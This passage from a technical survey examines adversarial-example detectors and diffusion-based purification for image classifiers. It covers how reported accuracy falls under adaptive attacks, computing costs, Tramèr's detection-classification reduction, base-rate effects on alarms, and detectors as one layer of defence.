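DiffPure's reported accuracy, like other early results for diffusion-based purification, fell under stronger attacks. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, the original paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% for DiffPure under a stronger attack, close to the 48.0% that Sun and colleagues measured. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, had already warned that researchers were testing purification with attacks often designed for adversarial training. Purification is hard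 to attack because it runs the network dozens of times, so computing the full gradient takes a lot of memory, and because its random noise changes the gradient on each run. The stronger attacks compute the gradient through the whole process and average it over many runs.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of attack. For the same DiffPure system on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues measured 81.9% accuracy under an attack that computes gradients as if purification left the image unchanged, 66.7% under AutoAttack and 47.2% under DiffAttack. On ImageNet, a 2022 variant that steers the purified image towards the incoming one kept only 0.39% accuracy.

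How well purification works also depends on what kind of change the attacker makes. In *NAPPure*, standard purification kept 43.2% accuracy on traffic signs that an attacker had blurred, partly covered or distorted. A version designed for such changes kept 70.8%, but using it requires knowing in advance which kind of change to expect.

### Computing time

The table gives the time per image on one graphics card. The cards differ, so times are directly comparable only within the same card.

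| Method | Card | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis detector | RTX 3090 | 0.03 s | 0.07 s |
| EPS-AD | RTX 3090 | 0.04 s | 2.4 s |
| DiffPure | A100 | 3.9 s | 9.0 s |
| DiffPure with noise set per image | A100 | 4.5 s | 14.4 s |
| DiffPure | H100 | – | 4.1 s |
| Lee and Kim's purification, eight runs | H100 | – | 47.0 s |
| NADD | H100 | – | 1.1 s |

EPS-AD takes little time on small pictures, but checking 10,000 ImageNet pictures would take about 6.6 hours, compared with 12 minutes for the Mahalanobis detector. Shrinking the pictures to 128 × 128 pixels cut the time to 0.78 seconds per picture, and the area under the ROC curve for the L2 version of FGSM was still 0.999.

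The computation required also limits how thoroughly researchers can test these defences. Sun and colleagues' main attack on CIFAR-10 takes 200 steps and averages 20 gradients at each, so it runs the defence 4,000 times per image. They therefore tested only 512 images.

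## What would show that a detector works?

A detector protects a classifier if no image within the attacker's budget both passes the detector and gets a wrong label. A test on static attacks checks very few of those images. With an L∞ budget of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which allows about 10 to the power 3,780 altered images. A static attack produces one of them, without taking the detector into account. A 99% detection rate therefore means that the detector flags nearly all the images this attack produces, but others within the budget may still pass.

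Nobody can check every candidate image, so researchers use an adaptive attack to search for one that the detector misses. Finding one proves that the detector fails on that image, but finding none means either that no such image exists or that the search was poor. The detector that measures uncertainty by switching off random units still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then changed the quantity that the attack minimised, and the new attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

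If an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, that is a sign that its search for adversarial images is poor. With no limit, the attacker could submit a clean picture of another class, so a good attack should succeed almost every time. In the paper that introduced feature squeezing, the unlimited attack on MNIST succeeded at most 68% of the time, so its search was missing solutions that certainly existed.

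### The 2017 re-tests and their advice

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten. Six were much less effective than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Against an attacker who did know, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Later re-evaluations have mostly defeated newer detectors too.

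Carlini and Wagner's advice to designers is simple, but they found that the teams behind most of the seven papers had followed none of it:

- Test against strong iterative attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues created FGSM to show that networks behave almost linearly, so it is a reasonable first test but a weak last one.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector also fails.
- Use more than MNIST. Kernel density was the most effective of the ten on MNIST and useless on CIFAR-10.
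- Report the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%, or better, the whole ROC curve. A detector with 60% accuracy may be useful if all its errors are missed attacks, but not if many of them are false alarms.
- Publish the code. For seven of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner could not get it even by asking.

Independent re-tests also matter, because a designer's failure to break a detector is only weak evidence that nobody can. Designers tried adaptive attacks on their own detectors for feature squeezing, the local-dimension detector and the noise test, and outsiders later evaded all three far more often.

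### How a robust detector yields a robust classifier

There is also a way to judge a claim without attacking anything. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone who has a detector robust to changes of size ε can build from it a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Here the detector and its classifier count as one system, which either returns a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on a clean image if it labels that image correctly and, for every altered image within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. The new classifier works as follows:

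1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of the incoming one for an image that the system accepts, and use that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, pick a label at random.

Suppose that ε is 8 steps and the system is robust on a clean photograph of a dog. An attacker changes the photograph by at most 4 steps. If the system accepts the altered image, it must label it "dog", because the image is within 8 steps of the original. If the system rejects the image, the new classifier searches all images within 4 steps of it. The search must find an image that the system accepts, since the clean photograph is one. It may find a different one first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the clean photograph, so the system must label it "dog" too. The same argument applies to every clean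 image on which the original system is robust, so the new classifier labels each of them correctly after any change of up to 4 steps.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111, a receiver can detect one or two wrong digits but can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 differs from the received message in fewer digits.

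The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. This includes the L0, L2 and L∞ norms, but not the usual way of measuring adversarial patches, which counts the altered pixels in one connected area. The proof also requires the system to be robust to every image within ε, not just to those from a few attacks. It sets no limit on the classifier's running time. Even with a radius of 4 steps, the classifier's search covers up to 10²⁹³¹ images, so nobody could run it in full.

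Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever another image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. This detector is also slow, and it may reject every clean image on which the classifier was not robust.

### Claims that prove too much

The reduction is useful because robust classifiers have been studied longer and tested more thoroughly than detectors. If a detector's published results imply a classifier far better than any known, either the designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or the results are wrong.

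Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For most of them, he had to estimate robust accuracy by subtracting three published error rates from 100%: the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For example, a system that mislabels 5% of clean images, flags 20% of them and misses 19% of attacks has a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The table compares detectors described in earlier sections with the best robust classifier Tramèr had for half the budget.

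| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
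| Late principal components | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors exceeded the best classifier. The main reason is that most of the published rates came from static attacks, and Tramèr treats those rates as estimates of the worst case. The table would contradict a paper that presented such rates as robustness, but not one that reported only how often a detector catches attackers unaware of it.

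Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The noise test was one of the two detectors with believable figures, but Tramèr and three colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 0% in 2020.

Classifiers have improved, but the most extreme detector claims still imply higher robust accuracy than the best of them achieve. In Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, which included no classifier newer than 2024, the highest robust accuracy was 75.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.1% on ImageNet at 4/255. Even at larger perturbation budgets, the Mahalanobis figure implies 81% on CIFAR-10 (at 10/255) and the principal-component figure implies 76% on ImageNet (at 5/255). By the same reasoning, a new detector with more than 75.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, or more than 62.1% on ImageNet at 8/255, would imply a record-breaking classifier.

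### Could detection still be easier in practice?

But the implied classifier is too slow to use in practice, so the reduction doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier is possible. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, and Tramèr concedes that his theorem doesn't show that detection is hard on those tasks.

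He answers that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness on ordinary images. Robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the errors arise on new images. For one artificial task, robustness has been proved to require more training examples, however much computation is available. The implied classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, so all its extra robustness would have to come from a long search when it classifies an image.

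More recent theory gives the reply some support. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove that a defence that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. But their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and uses specially constructed tasks with many valid answers per input. For classification, they prove that every task that is easy enough to learn has either a defence that withstands all attackers with roughly the square root of the defence's computing resources, or an attack that fools all defenders with roughly the square root of the attacker's. The theorem does not establish which of these holds for photographs. They also cite a 2022 evaluation of defences that adapt to each input, in which none improved on fixed models under adaptive attack, though all needed more computation to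 run.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, allow a direct comparison between detectors and classifiers. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the certified detector in Tramèr's paper had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37%. The certified classifier had 33% at that budget and 39% at half of it. The option to reject images helped, but only by about as much as the reduction predicts.

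The reduction applies to systems that classify images one at a time. Zhou and colleagues cite it as a reason to test batches instead, since a batch test doesn't have to identify which images are adversarial.

### When attacks are rare

Even a detector that performs as advertised can be useless if few images are adversarial. If a is the adversarial share of incoming images, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

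share of alarms that are real = d · a / [d · a + f · (1 − a)]

Feature squeezing caught about 85% of static attacks on CIFAR-10 and flagged about 5% of clean images. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a million images include 100 adversarial ones, and the detector catches 85 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,900 clean images, or 49,995, so only 0.17% of its alarms are real. The table shows what happens when the rates change.

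| Adversarial share | Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms per million images | False alarms per million images | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 5% | 85 | 49,995 | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.20% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 1% | 85 | 9,999 | 0.84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 0.01% | 85 | 100 | 46% |
| 1 in 10 | 85% | 5% | 85,000 | 45,000 | 65% |

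Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than detecting every adversarial image, which makes little difference. At 30 seconds per alarm, a person would need about 417 hours to review the alarms in the first row. If an attacker can evade the detector, the 85 real alarms disappear and the person still has to review the 49,995 false ones.

When attacks are rare, a detector needs a very low false positive rate, and the usual test sets are too small to confirm one. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.01% would flag about one of them. Even if it flagged none, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03%, or 300 false alarms per million clean images.

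### Comparing detectors side by side

Published detection rates are hard to compare because researchers use different classifiers, budgets and thresholds. In 2021, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors under common conditions on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a dataset of house numbers and a small version of ImageNet. They also released their testing code and a website where others can add results. They point out that Carlini and Wagner had shown that detectors can be broken but had not compared how well they perform. None of the attacks in their own comparison takes the detector into account, so it does not test whether an attacker who knows about a detector can break it.

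A ranking of detectors based on static attacks may not hold under adaptive ones. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, measuring spread worked better against ordinary PGD than measuring the response to noise did, but it worked worse when the attack targeted the measure being tested.

Rankings also change with the share of adversarial images, sometimes for no clear reason. Zhou and colleagues compared USAD with MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, two other tests that combine several kernels. For batches of 50 adversarial images, MMDAgg flagged 91% and MMD-FUSE 100% in one experiment. In another experiment with the same stated settings, the two figures were reversed, which suggests that the labels were switched in one table. With only 20 adversarial images in the batch, MMDAgg flagged 55%, MMD-FUSE 17% and USAD 90%.

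Tramèr recommends that designers report robust accuracy with rejection, which would let readers compare detectors directly with robust classifiers. Some papers report only the area under the ROC curve, which isn't enough to calculate this measure.

### Running cost and harmless changes

A fair comparison should include how much computation each detector needs. Feature squeezing with three squeezers runs the classifier four times per image. Carlini and Wagner ran it 30 times per image for the dropout detector, and USAD's noise measure runs it on 200 noisy copies of each image. At the speeds reported for ImageNet pictures, a service that receives a million pictures a day would need about 28 graphics cards to run the diffusion-based detector EPS-AD and one to run the Mahalanobis detector.

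The comparison should also include clean images from sources other than the one used to set the threshold. SAEgis's false positive rate rose from an intended 2% to 16% on a different kind of picture. A proper test should therefore include images from new cameras, images taken in poor light and resaved JPEG files, and an operator has to measure the false positive rate again when the incoming images change.

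### A detector as one layer of defence

Detectors may still be worth using because many attackers are less capable than the ones in adaptive tests. They may not know that a detector exists, or they may be able to submit only a few images. The 2019 paper *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* extends this idea to attackers with limited running time. It describes a server that returns only a label or a refusal, and its security guarantee allows adversarial images to exist as long as finding one would take the attacker too long.

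Keeping a model secret protects it less than one might expect. Fenaux and Kerschbaum surveyed recent attacks and found that information about the model helps attackers most, but attackers without it did almost as well when they knew about the training data or the training process. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the dropout detector on MNIST, images made for a substitute trained on different data fooled the real system 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the changes to the images were 15% larger on average.

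Limits on queries are more promising. Some attackers search by submitting one altered image after another and watching the response, and a detector can expose this. Suppose it flags 85% of an attacker's queries and 5% of an honest user's. After 100 images, the attacker has triggered about 85 alarms and the honest user about 5. The operator can't block people after a single alarm, because an honest user has a 99.4% chance of triggering at least one in 100 images. But a limit of 20 alarms would stop the attacker early and almost never affect honest users, provided that their false alarms are independent. They might not be independent for someone with a grainy camera, who could exceed the limit quickly.

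An attacker can get around this protection by spreading the queries over many accounts, or by doing the whole search on a substitute model and submitting only the finished image. In the second case, the detector has only one chance to flag the image.

Layering detectors can also save computing time. If a fast detector flags 5% of a million images, running EPS-AD on only those takes about 33 hours on one card, compared with 28 days for all of them. EPS-AD would also remove many false alarms, unless both detectors react to the same harmless features, such as grain. But an adversarial image that passes the fast detector never reaches EPS-AD, so layering catches fewer attacks than running both on every image. An operator who needs protection from informed attackers would do better to put the detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which keeps some of its accuracy even when the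 detector misses everything.
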